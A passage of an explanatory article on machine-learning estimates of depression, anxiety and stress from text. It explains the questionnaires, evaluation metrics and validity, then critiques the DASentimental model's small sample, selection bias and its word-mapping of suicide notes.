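# Estimating depression, anxiety and stress from written text with machine learning: how valid the estimates are and what wrong ones do

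## How depression, anxiety and stress are measured, and how text becomes a score

Computer programs can estimate how depressed, anxious or stressed people are from what they write. A program takes in a text, such as a diary entry, a few months of tweets, an interview transcript or a conversation with a chatbot, and returns a number or a label such as "depressed". To build one, researchers collect texts from people whose state they already know, usually from a questionnaire and sometimes a clinician, and fit a statistical model that links features of the writing to the known scores. They can then apply the model to people who haven't filled in a questionnaire. Most of this work concerns depression, and most of it is recent. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 papers, 95 of them published since 2020.

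The questionnaire or diagnosis is the model's target, so its faults become the model's faults. That makes the questionnaires the place to begin.

### Three questionnaires

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) asks how often nine problems have bothered a person over the last two weeks: little interest or pleasure, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because clinicians would find those numbers easy to remember. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. The PHQ-8 omits the item on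 thoughts of death or self-harm.

Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, built the GAD-7 on the same pattern. Its seven items cover nervousness, being unable to stop worrying, worrying about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and fear that something awful might happen. The items again cover the past two weeks, and the total score runs from 0 to 21.

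The DASS-21 (Depression Anxiety Stress Scales) also measures stress. It has seven items each for depression, anxiety and stress, asks about the past week, and gives each state a separate raw score from 0 to 21. UNSW, the Australian university that distributes the scale, tells users in its *DASS FAQ (Frequently Asked Questions)* to double these scores so that they match the older 42-item version. Published DASS-21 scores may therefore be out of 21 or 42. The severity cutoffs also differ between the three scales. In a scoring guide from Camden Council in London, a raw score of 8 means moderate depression, severe anxiety or mild stress, depending on the scale.

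The GAD-7 and the DASS-21 define anxiety somewhat differently. According to UNSW's *Overview of the DASS and its uses*, people who score high on the DASS Anxiety scale are panicky and shaky, with a dry mouth and a pounding heart. Trouble relaxing and irritability count as anxiety on the GAD-7 but as stress on the DASS, and UNSW describes the DASS Stress scale as quite similar to the diagnosis of generalized anxiety disorder. A study that reports predicting anxiety from text may therefore have predicted either worry or panic, depending on the questionnaire it used.

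### A score and a diagnosis

A diagnosis of major depression depends on which symptoms a person has as well as how many points they score. The rule that Kroenke and colleagues adopted from the American diagnostic manual requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days (suicidal thoughts count if they occur at all), and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. Suppose two people each score 10. One has five symptoms, including low mood, on more than half the days, at two points each. The other sleeps badly, feels tired and overeats nearly every day, which makes nine points, and has some trouble concentrating, which adds one. Only the first meets the symptom rule, because the second has just three qualifying symptoms and neither low mood nor loss of interest. Before diagnosing the first person, a clinician must also rule out physical causes, normal bereavement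 and a history of mania.

The GAD-7 also covers only two weeks, while a diagnosis of generalized anxiety disorder requires six months of symptoms. Spitzer and colleagues found that 67% of patients who scored 10 or more had been anxious for that long. Questionnaires still agree with interviews fairly well. For example, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 identified 88% of the patients whom an interviewer diagnosed with major depression. But even a model that predicts questionnaire scores perfectly does not establish a diagnosis.

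UNSW treats depression, anxiety and stress as matters of degree and does not intend the DASS-21 for diagnosis. It calls any single clinical cut-off "necessarily arbitrary" and tells anyone who runs the scale on a computer not to give respondents an automated interpretation, because this can be "misleading and potentially dangerous". A program that labels people from their writing gives such an interpretation without asking them the scale's questions.

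Many studies use a proxy label in place of a questionnaire or diagnosis. The proxy may be membership of a depression forum, a post announcing "I have depression", or certain keywords. Proxy labels are easy to obtain, so researchers can gather very large collections of text. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) excluded such studies from their meta-analysis, *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, because keyword labels ignore context and automatic sentiment tools may confuse sadness with clinical depression.

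### Why the three states are hard to tell apart

People who score high on one of these scales tend to score high on the others. In the GAD-7 study, anxiety scores correlated about as strongly with the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire (r = 0.75), as with two established anxiety scales (r = 0.72 and 0.74). A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

Spitzer and colleagues still had reasons to treat depression and anxiety as separate. Factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, put the depression items in one group and the anxiety items in another. Also, 99 of the 169 patients with severe anxiety scores did not have severe depression scores.

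UNSW reports that the DASS scales typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.7 with each other, and attributes this to shared causes, such as genetic vulnerability and bad circumstances, rather than to overlap in meaning. In *The short-form version of the Depression Anxiety Stress Scales (DASS-21)*, Henry and Crawford (2005) analyzed answers from 1,794 British adults. The model that fit best had one general distress factor, which ran through all 21 items, and smaller factors specific to depression, anxiety and stress. In *Dimensionality and reliability of the Depression Anxiety Stress Scales 21 among adolescents*, Naumova (2022) studied 4,202 secondary school students in North Macedonia and found so little beyond the general factor that she advised against using the separate scores. The stress items were the weakest because they mainly measured general distress. The differences between depression, anxiety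 and stress therefore seem real but small compared with what the three states share, and in some groups the differences nearly disappear.

Depression, anxiety and stress are even harder to tell apart in text. Researchers often describe emotional words by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activating they are). All three states are unpleasant, so valence hardly separates them. Arousal could in principle distinguish depression, which involves slowness and lack of initiative, from the other two, but it does little to separate anxiety from stress because both involve high activation.

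### One sentence, four sets of numbers

A statistical model needs numbers as input. Suppose someone writes, "I am not sad, but I always feel tired and nothing helps." There are four common ways to turn this sentence into numbers.

**Word counts.** The program counts how often each word in its vocabulary occurs in the text. Here "I" gets 2, the other ten words in the sentence get 1 each, and thousands of absent words get 0. A model can then learn a weight for each word. The counts don't show that "tired" and "exhausted" are related, so the model can't use a word that never appeared in its training text.

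**Emotion lexicon scores.** An emotion lexicon is a list of words with ratings or categories of feeling. With a category lexicon, the program counts matches. If "sad" and "tired" are on the negative list, 2 of the sentence's 12 words match, giving a score of 17%. With a rating lexicon, the program averages the ratings of the words it finds. If "sad" has a valence (pleasantness) of 2 on a scale from 1 to 9, "tired" 3 and "helps" 7 (invented values), the mean is 4. Both methods count "sad" although the writer said "not sad", and the rating lexicon treats "helps" as pleasant although the writer said that nothing helps.

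**Embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. An algorithm learns these numbers from large amounts of text, giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. With only two numbers per word, "sad" might be (0.9, 0.2), "tired" (0.7, 0.4) and "helps" (−0.4, 0.3), and their average, (0.4, 0.3), would represent the text. "Exhausted" would be close to "tired", so the model can handle it even if the texts used to train the model didn't include it. Averaging discards word order. Moving the "not" elsewhere in the sentence changes none of the numbers described so far.

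**Large language models**, which also run today's chatbots, process each word in the context of the others, so "not sad" can produce a different result from "sad". Researchers either extract the model's internal numbers for the whole text and feed them to a simpler model, or ask the model for a PHQ-9 total and get back, say, 11. That answer looks like a questionnaire score, but the sentence bears on only two or three of the nine items. It mentions tiredness and hints at hopelessness, but contains nothing about appetite, concentration or suicidal thoughts. The model has to fill in the missing items based on what usually occurs together in the text it learned from.

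In the review by Fisher and colleagues, 9% of the results came from plain word counts, 12% from lexicons, 24% from older embeddings and 37% from transformers, the type of neural network that includes large language models. The rest came from a mix of methods.

### Which words go with depression

The best-studied signal is the use of first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me", "my"). The theory is that depressed people are preoccupied with themselves. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 published and unpublished correlations from 3,758 people and found r = 0.13. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (Tackman and colleagues, 2019) combined data on 4,754 people from six laboratories and found r = 0.10. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that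 the other accounts for, so pronoun use accounts for one or two percent of the variation in depression between people.

The use of "I" is also not specific to depression. Tackman's team measured depression and negative emotionality, which is the general tendency to feel bad. Controlling for negative emotionality removed most of the link between depression and "I", while controlling for depression had little effect on the link between negative emotionality and "I". They concluded that the pronoun is better seen as a marker of proneness to distress.

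Emotion words are somewhat better indicators of depression, at least in some study designs. Tølbøll (2019), in *Linguistic features in depression*, compared depressed with healthy people and found that the depressed group used negative emotion words more (by 0.72 standard deviations) and positive ones less (by 0.38). The first figure rests on six studies and shows signs of publication bias, the tendency for null results to go unpublished. In studies that related word use to the severity of depression across a whole group, the correlations were only 0.12 for negative words and −0.21 for positive ones. The comparisons of patients with healthy volunteers probably show a stronger link partly because they leave out the many people in between, who are hard to classify and make up much of any real population.

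A third candidate is absolutist words such as "always", "never" and "completely", which may reflect all-or-nothing thinking. *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone) proposed them as a marker specific to anxiety, depression and suicidal ideation, and *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from writing to speech. A marker shared by all of these conditions might distinguish people who have any of them from people who have none, but it would not distinguish anxiety from depression.

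No single word category comes near to identifying a depressed person, and so models combine hundreds of weak signals.

### Measuring how well a model does

A model can predict a score, such as a PHQ-9 total of 13, which is called regression, or a label, which is called classification. Classification needs a cut-off, the score at which a continuous estimate becomes "depressed" or "high".

For regression, researchers usually report the correlation between estimated and true scores, or the explained variance, R². An R² of 0.25 means that the estimates account for a quarter of the variation in people's true scores. A model that places everyone exactly five points too high has a perfect correlation but a lower R², because R² is computed from the errors. R² falls below zero when a model does worse than giving everyone the average score.

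Classification measures are easiest to understand in a table. Suppose a model classifies texts from 100 people, 20 of whom are depressed according to a questionnaire.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not depressed | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

- **Base rate**, the share of the population with the condition: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- **Sensitivity** (or recall), the share of true cases that the model flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
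- **Specificity**, the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 64 of 80, or 80%.
- **Positive predictive value** (or precision), the share of flagged people who have the condition: 15 of 31, or 48%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it falls as the condition gets rarer.
- **Accuracy**, the share of all people whom the model labels correctly: 79 of 100, or 79%.

Papers often report accuracy, which can be very misleading. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 80 of these 100 people, more than the model. The same problem appears in a 2024 study by de Hond, listed by Fisher and colleagues. Its model used cancer patients' emails to their care teams and had an accuracy of 92.5% but a sensitivity of 13%. Only 127 of the 4,070 patients had a recorded depression diagnosis, so calling no one depressed would have been right for 97% of them.

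AUC doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table holds 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and with an AUC of 0.79 the depressed person would score higher in 1,264 of them. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are right. For example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should turn out to have the condition.

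Fisher and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.79. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.71, which is less impressive because guessing would score 0.5. They used the best model from each paper, so these figures are somewhat high. They also excluded studies that relied only on social media, so the figures do not cover tweets.

It is not yet clear which way of turning text into numbers works best. Lexicon features had the highest accuracy in that review, 0.86 against 0.81 for transformers, but from only five studies. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in 15 models, with r = 0.74 for embeddings and 0.51 for traditional features. They converted these values from sensitivity and specificity, so they are not comparable with the 0.10 for pronouns. Of the study characteristics Fisher's team tested, only the source of the text explained the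 differences in accuracy, which was 0.84 for structured clinical interviews and 0.70 for conversations with therapists. What people are asked to talk about may therefore affect accuracy more than the algorithm does.

All such figures should come from people whose texts were not used to train the model. In cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. All texts by one writer must stay in the same part, or the model can score well by recognizing the writer. External validation is stricter because it tests the finished model on people or texts from a different source.

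### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing has changed. Kroenke and colleagues had patients fill in the PHQ-9 and answer it again by telephone within 48 hours, and the two scores correlated 0.84. For the GAD-7, repeated within a week, the correlation was 0.83. Over longer gaps, a difference in scores could reflect a real change in mood rather than measurement error, so researchers also use internal consistency, which reflects how well the items of one questionnaire agree with each other at a single sitting.

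Unreliable measures put a ceiling on any correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose the PHQ-9 has a reliability of 0.84 and a text-based score has a reliability of 0.70, a made-up but plausible value for short texts. The observed correlation between them would be √(0.84 × 0.70) = 0.77 even if both reflected exactly the same underlying state, with a true correlation of 1. If the true correlation were 0.6, the observed one would be 0.46. A modest correlation can therefore come from noisy measurement as well as from a weak relationship. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people write their text minutes after filling in the questionnaire, the same passing mood affects both, and the observed correlation may be higher than the formula predicts.

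Rearranging the formula shows more clearly how much the DASS-21 scales differ. In *Academic involution behavior, perceived academic involution climate, and English learning intention*, a study of college students, the three scales correlated between 0.87 and 0.89, and each had an internal consistency of about 0.92. Dividing the correlations by the internal consistency puts the true correlations at 0.95 to 0.97. In a sample like that, a model trained to estimate stress would in effect be estimating general distress.

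A reliable measure can still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Validity for text models comes in several kinds. Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted standard, such as a questionnaire or an interview. Discriminant validity means that a depression estimate follows depression more closely than anxiety or general unhappiness. Developers can rarely show this unless they also measured those other states. A third kind, transfer, is whether the model still works on new people and other types of text.

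Agreement with a criterion does not guarantee the other two. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, note that a text also reflects its topic, its genre and its author's background and style, and that a model may predict a score from these without measuring the state. Their own experiment gives an idea of how much worse a model can perform on a different kind of text. They had language models play invented people, fill in questionnaires and explain each answer, then trained a model on the results together with the invented people's personality traits and backgrounds. It explained 56% of the variance in PHQ-9 scores. On transcribed speech from 63 depressed patients and 52 other people, using only the features they could compute from the words, the best accuracy was 68%, compared with 55% for labelling everyone a patient.

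## A model trained on 200 people's lists of emotion words

Many models that estimate distress from text were trained on data from a few hundred people or fewer. DASentimental is worth examining closely because its developers describe nearly every step and cover depression, anxiety and stress. In *DASentimental*, Fatima, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on ten emotion words from each of 200 people. Its estimates correlated at 0.70 with their depression scores, whereas the use of "I" correlates with depression at only about 0.1. But 200 people are too few to estimate the 0.70 correlation precisely, and the developers also used the same people's data to help choose the model.

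### From ten words to 362 numbers

The data came from the Emotional Recall Task, which Li, Masitah and Hills published in 2020. Each person listed ten words for the emotions they had felt in the past month, such as "anger", "hope" and "boredom", and filled in the DASS-21, which asks about only the past week. On average, about one in three had abnormal levels of depression, anxiety or stress.

The lists contained 526 different words. Fatima and colleagues merged related forms, such as "depressed" and "depression", which left 355 entries. They then turned each person's list into a row of 355 numbers, with a 1 for each entry on the list and a 0 for the rest. The 200 people listed only 2,000 words in total, so the model had an average of fewer than six examples of each entry to learn from.

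Rows of ones and zeros lose the order of the words, which may matter because people tend to recall the most prominent items first. To include order, the team used Small World of Words, a project that collects free associations by showing people a word and asking what it brings to mind. They built a network of 34,298 words and 328,936 links, in which two words are linked if one of them reminded at least two people of the other. Words near the top of people's lists tended to have more links than words near the bottom. The team therefore took the median number of links for each of the ten positions, scaled the ten values to add up to 1, and used them in place of the ones. If the first position had a weight of 0.14 and the last 0.07 (invented values), "sad" would count twice as much at the top of a list as at the end.

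The network also supplied distances. The distance between two words is the smallest number of links that connects them. For each list, the final model used seven numbers based on distance:

- the sum of the nine distances from each word to the next, which the paper calls coverage
- the entropy of the distances, which is zero if they are all equal and rises as they become more varied
- the total distance from the ten words to each of "depression", "anxiety", "stress", "happy" and "sad"

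On their own, such numbers are weak predictors. The total distance to "depression" correlated at −0.34 with depression scores, so more depressed people tended to list words closer to "depression". This distance accounts for about 12% of the variation in those scores.

With 355 words and seven distance measures, the model had 362 inputs. The team tried three algorithms. A decision tree, which sorts people by one feature at a time, learned nothing useful, and neither did an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences. The third was a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, and it worked. It had two layers of 25 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the result on. The team trained it separately for depression, anxiety and stress, and each version had

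362 × 25 + 25 × 25 + 25 = 9,700 weights.

Training used 150 people at a time, so there were about 65 weights per person.

A network with that many weights can overfit, which means it memorizes its training cases and then does badly on anyone new. The team used two common remedies. Dropout switches off a random 20% of the units in the second layer during training, and an L2 penalty discourages large weights. They also used four-fold cross-validation, which tests each network on the 50 people left out of its training. A network that had only memorized the other 150 would have failed this test, so the number of weights alone is no reason to dismiss the results.

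### What the network achieved

The table gives the explained variance, R², for different sets of inputs. Every row after the first uses the position weights.

| Inputs | Depression | Anxiety | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words present or absent | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Words weighted by position | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| + coverage and entropy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| + coverage, entropy, distances to "happy" and "sad" | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
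| + coverage, entropy, distances to "depression", "anxiety" and "stress" | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| + coverage, entropy and all five distances (final model) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Final model + distance to "fear" | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The position weights made the biggest difference. Without them, the network's estimates of anxiety and stress were hardly better than giving everyone the average score. This suggests that the emotions people list first are better indicators of their state than the ones they add to reach ten. The association network may not have been needed to discover this. Each weight depends only on a word's position, so any weights that decline from first to last might have worked as well. Fatima and colleagues report no comparison with such weights.

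The distance measures added less, and it is hard to tell which of them mattered. In the preprint's abstract, Fatima and colleagues called the distances to "sad" and "happy" crucial for estimating depression, but in the published abstract they gave that role to coverage. The results tables are the same in both versions. The R² values of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.46 are close enough that the interpretation could easily change.

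The published abstract also gives correlations of 0.44 for anxiety and 0.52 for stress, but these come from the version that included "fear". The final model's R² values correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.53.

R² is hard to picture, but the paper also reports the mean squared error, which converts into points on the questionnaire. For depression it was 18.5, and the square root of 18.5 is 4.3. So the typical error was 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 21. Taken together, the error and the R² imply that giving everyone the average score would have produced a typical error of 6.0 points:

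√(18.5 / (1 − 0.49)) = 6.0

The model therefore explained half the variance but reduced the typical error by less than a third. By the same calculation, the typical error for anxiety fell from 4.2 points to 3.7, and for stress from 5.1 to 4.3.

An error of 4.3 points is large enough to put an individual in the wrong severity band. On the usual bands for DASS-21 depression, a score of 4 or less is normal, 7 to 10 is moderate, and 11 or more is severe or worse. A person with a true score of 8 could easily get an estimate in the normal or severe range.

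The correlation of 0.70 is still high for an estimate based on ten words. This must be partly because people were asked directly how they had been feeling. Someone who starts the list with "depression" has more or less answered the questionnaire already. Ordinary writing contains much less direct information about feelings, so the figure doesn't apply to diaries or emails.

Li and colleagues had scored the same task with a simpler method, applying traditional statistics to people's own ratings of how pleasant each of their words was (its valence). Fatima and colleagues report that the neural network matched these correlations but did not beat them. That is useful if the aim is to do without the ratings, which ordinary texts don't come with. However, the stated purpose of DASentimental was to capture more than valence, and matching a valence-based score doesn't show that it does. A better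 test would have been to average published pleasantness ratings for the ten words and see how much the network added.

### How precise a correlation from 200 people is

If another 200 people had taken part, the correlation would have come out somewhat differently. The standard way to estimate by how much is to transform r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

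For r = 0.70, Fisher's z is 0.867. With 200 people the standard error is 0.071, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.728 to 1.007. This corresponds to a correlation between 0.62 and 0.76, or between 39% and 58% of the variance. For a single test fold of 50 people, the interval for the correlation is 0.52 to 0.82.

The intervals for the other two states are wider. The correlation is 0.48 for anxiety (interval 0.37 to 0.58) and 0.53 for stress (interval 0.42 to 0.62). These intervals overlap so much that the study provides little evidence that stress is easier to estimate than anxiety.

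The paper reports an R² for depression of 0.49 ± 0.01, but the 0.01 is the standard deviation over ten runs on the same 200 people, so it measures only how much the result varies between runs. The standard error from the sampling of people is about 0.05, five times as large. Repeated runs are still worthwhile because a single run can be lucky. In *The Illusion of Detection*, a preprint on detecting depression from voice recordings, Sha, Qualter and colleagues got accuracies from 0.50 to 0.76 with the same method by changing only the random seed.

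Even 0.62 to 0.76 is probably too narrow. The formula assumes one fixed model and independent test cases, whereas cross-validation produces four models from overlapping sets of people. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) generated artificial data on which a simple classifier was right 75% of the time, then compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. With 100 cases, the cross-validated estimates were often off by about 10 percentage points in either direction, whereas a simple coin-tossing formula gives 7. He found errors of a similar size in real brain-imaging data.

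Researchers often judge precision by how much the results vary between folds, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The folds share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated this way were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

### Choosing a model on the data that test it

Cross-validation keeps a model from scoring well just by memorizing its training cases. It doesn't correct for the chance involved when researchers try several models and keep the one with the best test results. That model's score probably reflects both its quality and a chance fit to these particular people, and the chance fit won't carry over to others.

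Fatima and colleagues made two choices this way. They settled the number of layers and units after repeated cross-validation on all 200 people. They then compared sets of inputs on the same 200 people and kept the one with the best results. By the time the final R² of 0.49 was calculated, everyone in the test folds had already influenced the design of the model. (The list of 355 words and the position weights also came from all 200 people, but this is a minor issue because neither involved the DASS-21 scores.)

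As a rough estimate of the second choice's effect, suppose that the five versions with distance measures were equally good at estimating depression, and that each R² had an independent error of 0.05. The highest of the five R² values would then be too high by about 0.06 on average. In reality this inflation should be smaller, because all five versions used the same people and so much of their error was shared. Tuning the network adds an unknown amount, since the paper doesn't give the number of designs the team tried.

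Nested cross-validation solves this problem by making the choice inside each training set. Suppose a team wants to decide between 10, 25 and 50 units per layer. With ordinary cross-validation, they might get R² values of 0.42, 0.49 and 0.44, and report 0.49. With nested cross-validation, they first set 50 people aside. They split the other 150 into three groups of 50, train each of the three designs on two groups, test it on the third, and rotate. They pick the design that does best, retrain it on all 150, and test it once on the 50 people they set aside. Then they start again with a different 50. The results might look like this:

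| People set aside | Design chosen using the other 150 | R² for the people set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 25 units | 0.47 |
| 51–100 | 10 units | 0.38 |
| 101–150 | 25 units | 0.45 |
| 151–200 | 50 units | 0.42 |

The average, 0.43, is the figure to report because it estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of design, works on new people. The chosen design varies from row to row, which suggests that 150 people are not enough to settle which design is best.

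Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested how much this matters by generating 50 random features for two equal groups. Because the features were unrelated to the groups, an unbiased test should give an accuracy of 50%. When they selected the ten most promising features and tuned the model on the full dataset before cross-validating, accuracy was well above 50% in small samples and still too high with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation gave about 50% at every sample size.

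They also measured the two kinds of leakage separately. Selecting features on the full dataset caused most of the bias, and tuning alone caused much less. With tuning alone, a flexible classifier's accuracy was significantly above chance at 56% of the sample sizes they tried, compared with only 2% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The flexible classifier's accuracy rose as they tried more settings.

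DASentimental was closer to the milder kind, because the team tuned the network and compared a handful of input sets rather than using everyone's scores to pick the most predictive of 355 words. The true R² is therefore probably somewhat below 0.49, but the result is unlikely to be mostly an artifact. The rise from 0.19 to 0.40 with position weights is also too large to be explained by picking the best of a few versions. Selection alone could explain the later gains, such as the one from 0.45 to 0.49.

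The danger of trying many analyses and reporting only the best grows quickly as samples shrink. Varoquaux took brain scans from one person, scrambled the labels so that the true accuracy was 50%, and ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 scanning sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four, the best variant reached 71%, which would have looked like a strong result even though the data contained no signal.

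### Why small studies report better results

Published studies with larger samples often report lower accuracy, even though more training data should make a model better, or at least no worse. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, half of them with 80 participants or fewer. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70.

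The same pattern occurs in research on language. *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2022) examined studies that used speech to tell people with dementia or other cognitive impairment from healthy people. Across 59 classifiers, reported accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm of the sample size. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, reported accuracy would be about 9 points lower in a study with ten times as many people.

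Berisha and colleagues blame overfitting together with publication bias. Suppose 20 teams each train a model on 50 people, and the true accuracy is 70%. Even if every team does everything correctly, some will get 60% and others 80%, and the teams that get 80% are more likely to publish. With 2,000 people per team, all would get close to 70%, so favoring the higher results would barely inflate the published accuracy. Larger studies may also include a more varied mix of people, which makes the task harder. Varoquaux considers this possibility for brain imaging, but notes that few studies have tested it by running the same analysis on both kinds of sample.

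A follow-up tried to work backwards from published results to the accuracy one should really expect. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, start from a learning curve:

accuracy = A + αnᵝ + error

Here n is the sample size and A is the accuracy that models approach as n grows. Because α and β are both negative, accuracy is below A in small samples and rises towards A as n grows. The error term accounts for luck and overfitting, whose effects shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The researchers assume that only results above some threshold get published, and estimate the curve that best explains the published results under that assumption.

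For detecting schizophrenia from brain scans, the estimate of A was 0.73, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.81. A study of 1,100 people that was not part of the calculation had found 0.80. For Alzheimer's disease, the estimate was 0.88, and a study of 85,721 people had found 0.91. The correction can still be too optimistic. For autism, it gave 0.87, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.93, while a study of 1,026 people had found 0.75.

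Saidi and colleagues' method can't supply a corrected figure for DASentimental, because it needs a collection of studies and they did not apply it to depression or to written text. But this field has all the conditions that produce the pattern: small samples, many possible analyses, and journals that prefer high accuracies. When two studies of similar tasks disagree, the larger one deserves more trust even if its result is less impressive.

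### How many people such a model needs

In *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, Riley, Snell and colleagues work out minimum sample sizes for linear regression, which estimates an outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs. An overfitted regression makes predictions that are too extreme. People with high predicted scores are less depressed than predicted, and people with low predicted scores are more depressed. Multiplying all the weights by a shrinkage factor below 1 can correct for this. In one of their examples, a model that predicted blood pressure from seven inputs in 262 patients needed a factor of 0.93.

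They recommend a sample large enough for the expected factor to be at least 0.9. It depends on the number of people n, the number of inputs p, and the R² in the training data:

shrinkage factor = 1 + (p − 2) / (n × ln(1 − R²))

The logarithm is negative, so the factor is below 1. It falls further as inputs are added or people are removed. R² is higher in the training data than in new people, and Riley and colleagues give a formula to convert one into the other.

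For depression, DASentimental has 362 inputs and an R² of 0.49 in new people, so the rule requires about 4,800 participants. For anxiety, where R² is 0.23, it requires more than 12,000, because a weaker signal is easier to confuse with noise. Under the same rule, 200 people can support about 17 inputs for depression and about 8 for anxiety.

A second requirement is a sample large enough to estimate the model's typical error to within 10%. In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues put the minimum at 234 people plus one for each input. A sample of 200 is therefore too small, however few inputs the model has.

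These rules are for ordinary regression without penalties, so they don't apply directly to a neural network with dropout and an L2 penalty. Ordinary regression could not find a unique solution with 362 inputs and 200 people, whereas the network clearly learned something. Penalties help by keeping the weights small. But as Riley and colleagues point out, they are not a full substitute for data, because researchers have to estimate the right penalty strength from the same small sample. A strong penalty is most needed when the model looks excellent by chance, but in that case the estimated penalty tends to be too weak.

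DASentimental is therefore likely to be unstable. Another 200 people would use a somewhat different set of words, and a network trained on their lists might have a similar overall R² but give the same individual noticeably different scores. Such differences matter a great deal when telling one person that they are depressed, though they may not matter much when comparing the averages of large groups.

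Fatima and colleagues described their approach as "limited by sample size" in the preprint's abstract, but not in the published one. In the published paper, they suggest that the small sample may be why the decision tree and the LSTM failed, and they call for larger datasets to improve the detection of stress. However, their limitations section is mainly about the model's inability to take context into account.

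The best remedy would be to test the finished model on new people. Fatima and colleagues have released it as a Python package, so another team could give the Emotional Recall Task and the DASS-21 to a new sample and run the model once, with no further tuning. If the correlation is near 0.70, about 400 people would be enough to measure it to within 0.05.

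## Emotion word lists applied to suicide notes

DASentimental was trained on lists of ten emotion words but was meant to estimate distress from ordinary prose. Fatima and colleagues applied it to 142 anonymized suicide notes, which Schoene and Dethlefs had gathered from newspaper articles and older collections. Nobody had measured the writers' depression, anxiety or stress, so there were no true scores to check the estimates against.

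The network accepts only the 355 words it was trained on, and people who write in sentences rather than lists mostly use other words, so the team first had to translate each note into the network's vocabulary.

### From prose to 355 known words

A program called a parser does the translation. It skips very common words such as "the" and keeps the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For each of these it finds the most similar of the 355 known words, using embeddings from an older algorithm called word2vec. The similarity of two words with embeddings x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

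similarity = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With the invented embeddings from the first section, "sad" (0.9, 0.2) and "tired" (0.7, 0.4) have a similarity of 0.96, while "sad" and "helps" (−0.4, 0.3) have a similarity of −0.65. If the most similar word on the word list has a similarity of at least 0.5, the parser replaces the writer's word with it. Otherwise, the parser drops the writer's word. The network then treats the replacements as if the writer had listed them as feelings.

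After a negation such as "not", the parser first swaps the next word for its antonym. "I am not happy" becomes "sad", which is reasonable. But "I am not sad" would presumably become "happy", although someone who denies being sad may not feel much at all. The swap also applies to only one word, so in "not wanting to worry anyone" the parser would apply the negation to "wanting" and leave "worry" unchanged.

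A similarity of 0.5 is weak evidence that two words mean the same thing. Opposites and words on the same topic occur in similar contexts, so word2vec gives them similar embeddings too.

### Two notes, word by word

In the preprint, Fatima and colleagues list the replacements for two notes. These are some of them:

| Note | Writer's word | Replacement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | heart | love | 0.53 |
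| First | goodbye | sad | 0.56 |
| First | job | good | 0.59 |
| First | doctor | patient | 0.67 |
| First | bad | horrible | 0.76 |
| First | worry | worry | 1.00 |
| Second | business | successful | 0.54 |
| Second | house | family | 0.56 |
| Second | sold (negated) | cheap | 0.75 |
| Second | thank | grateful | 0.76 |

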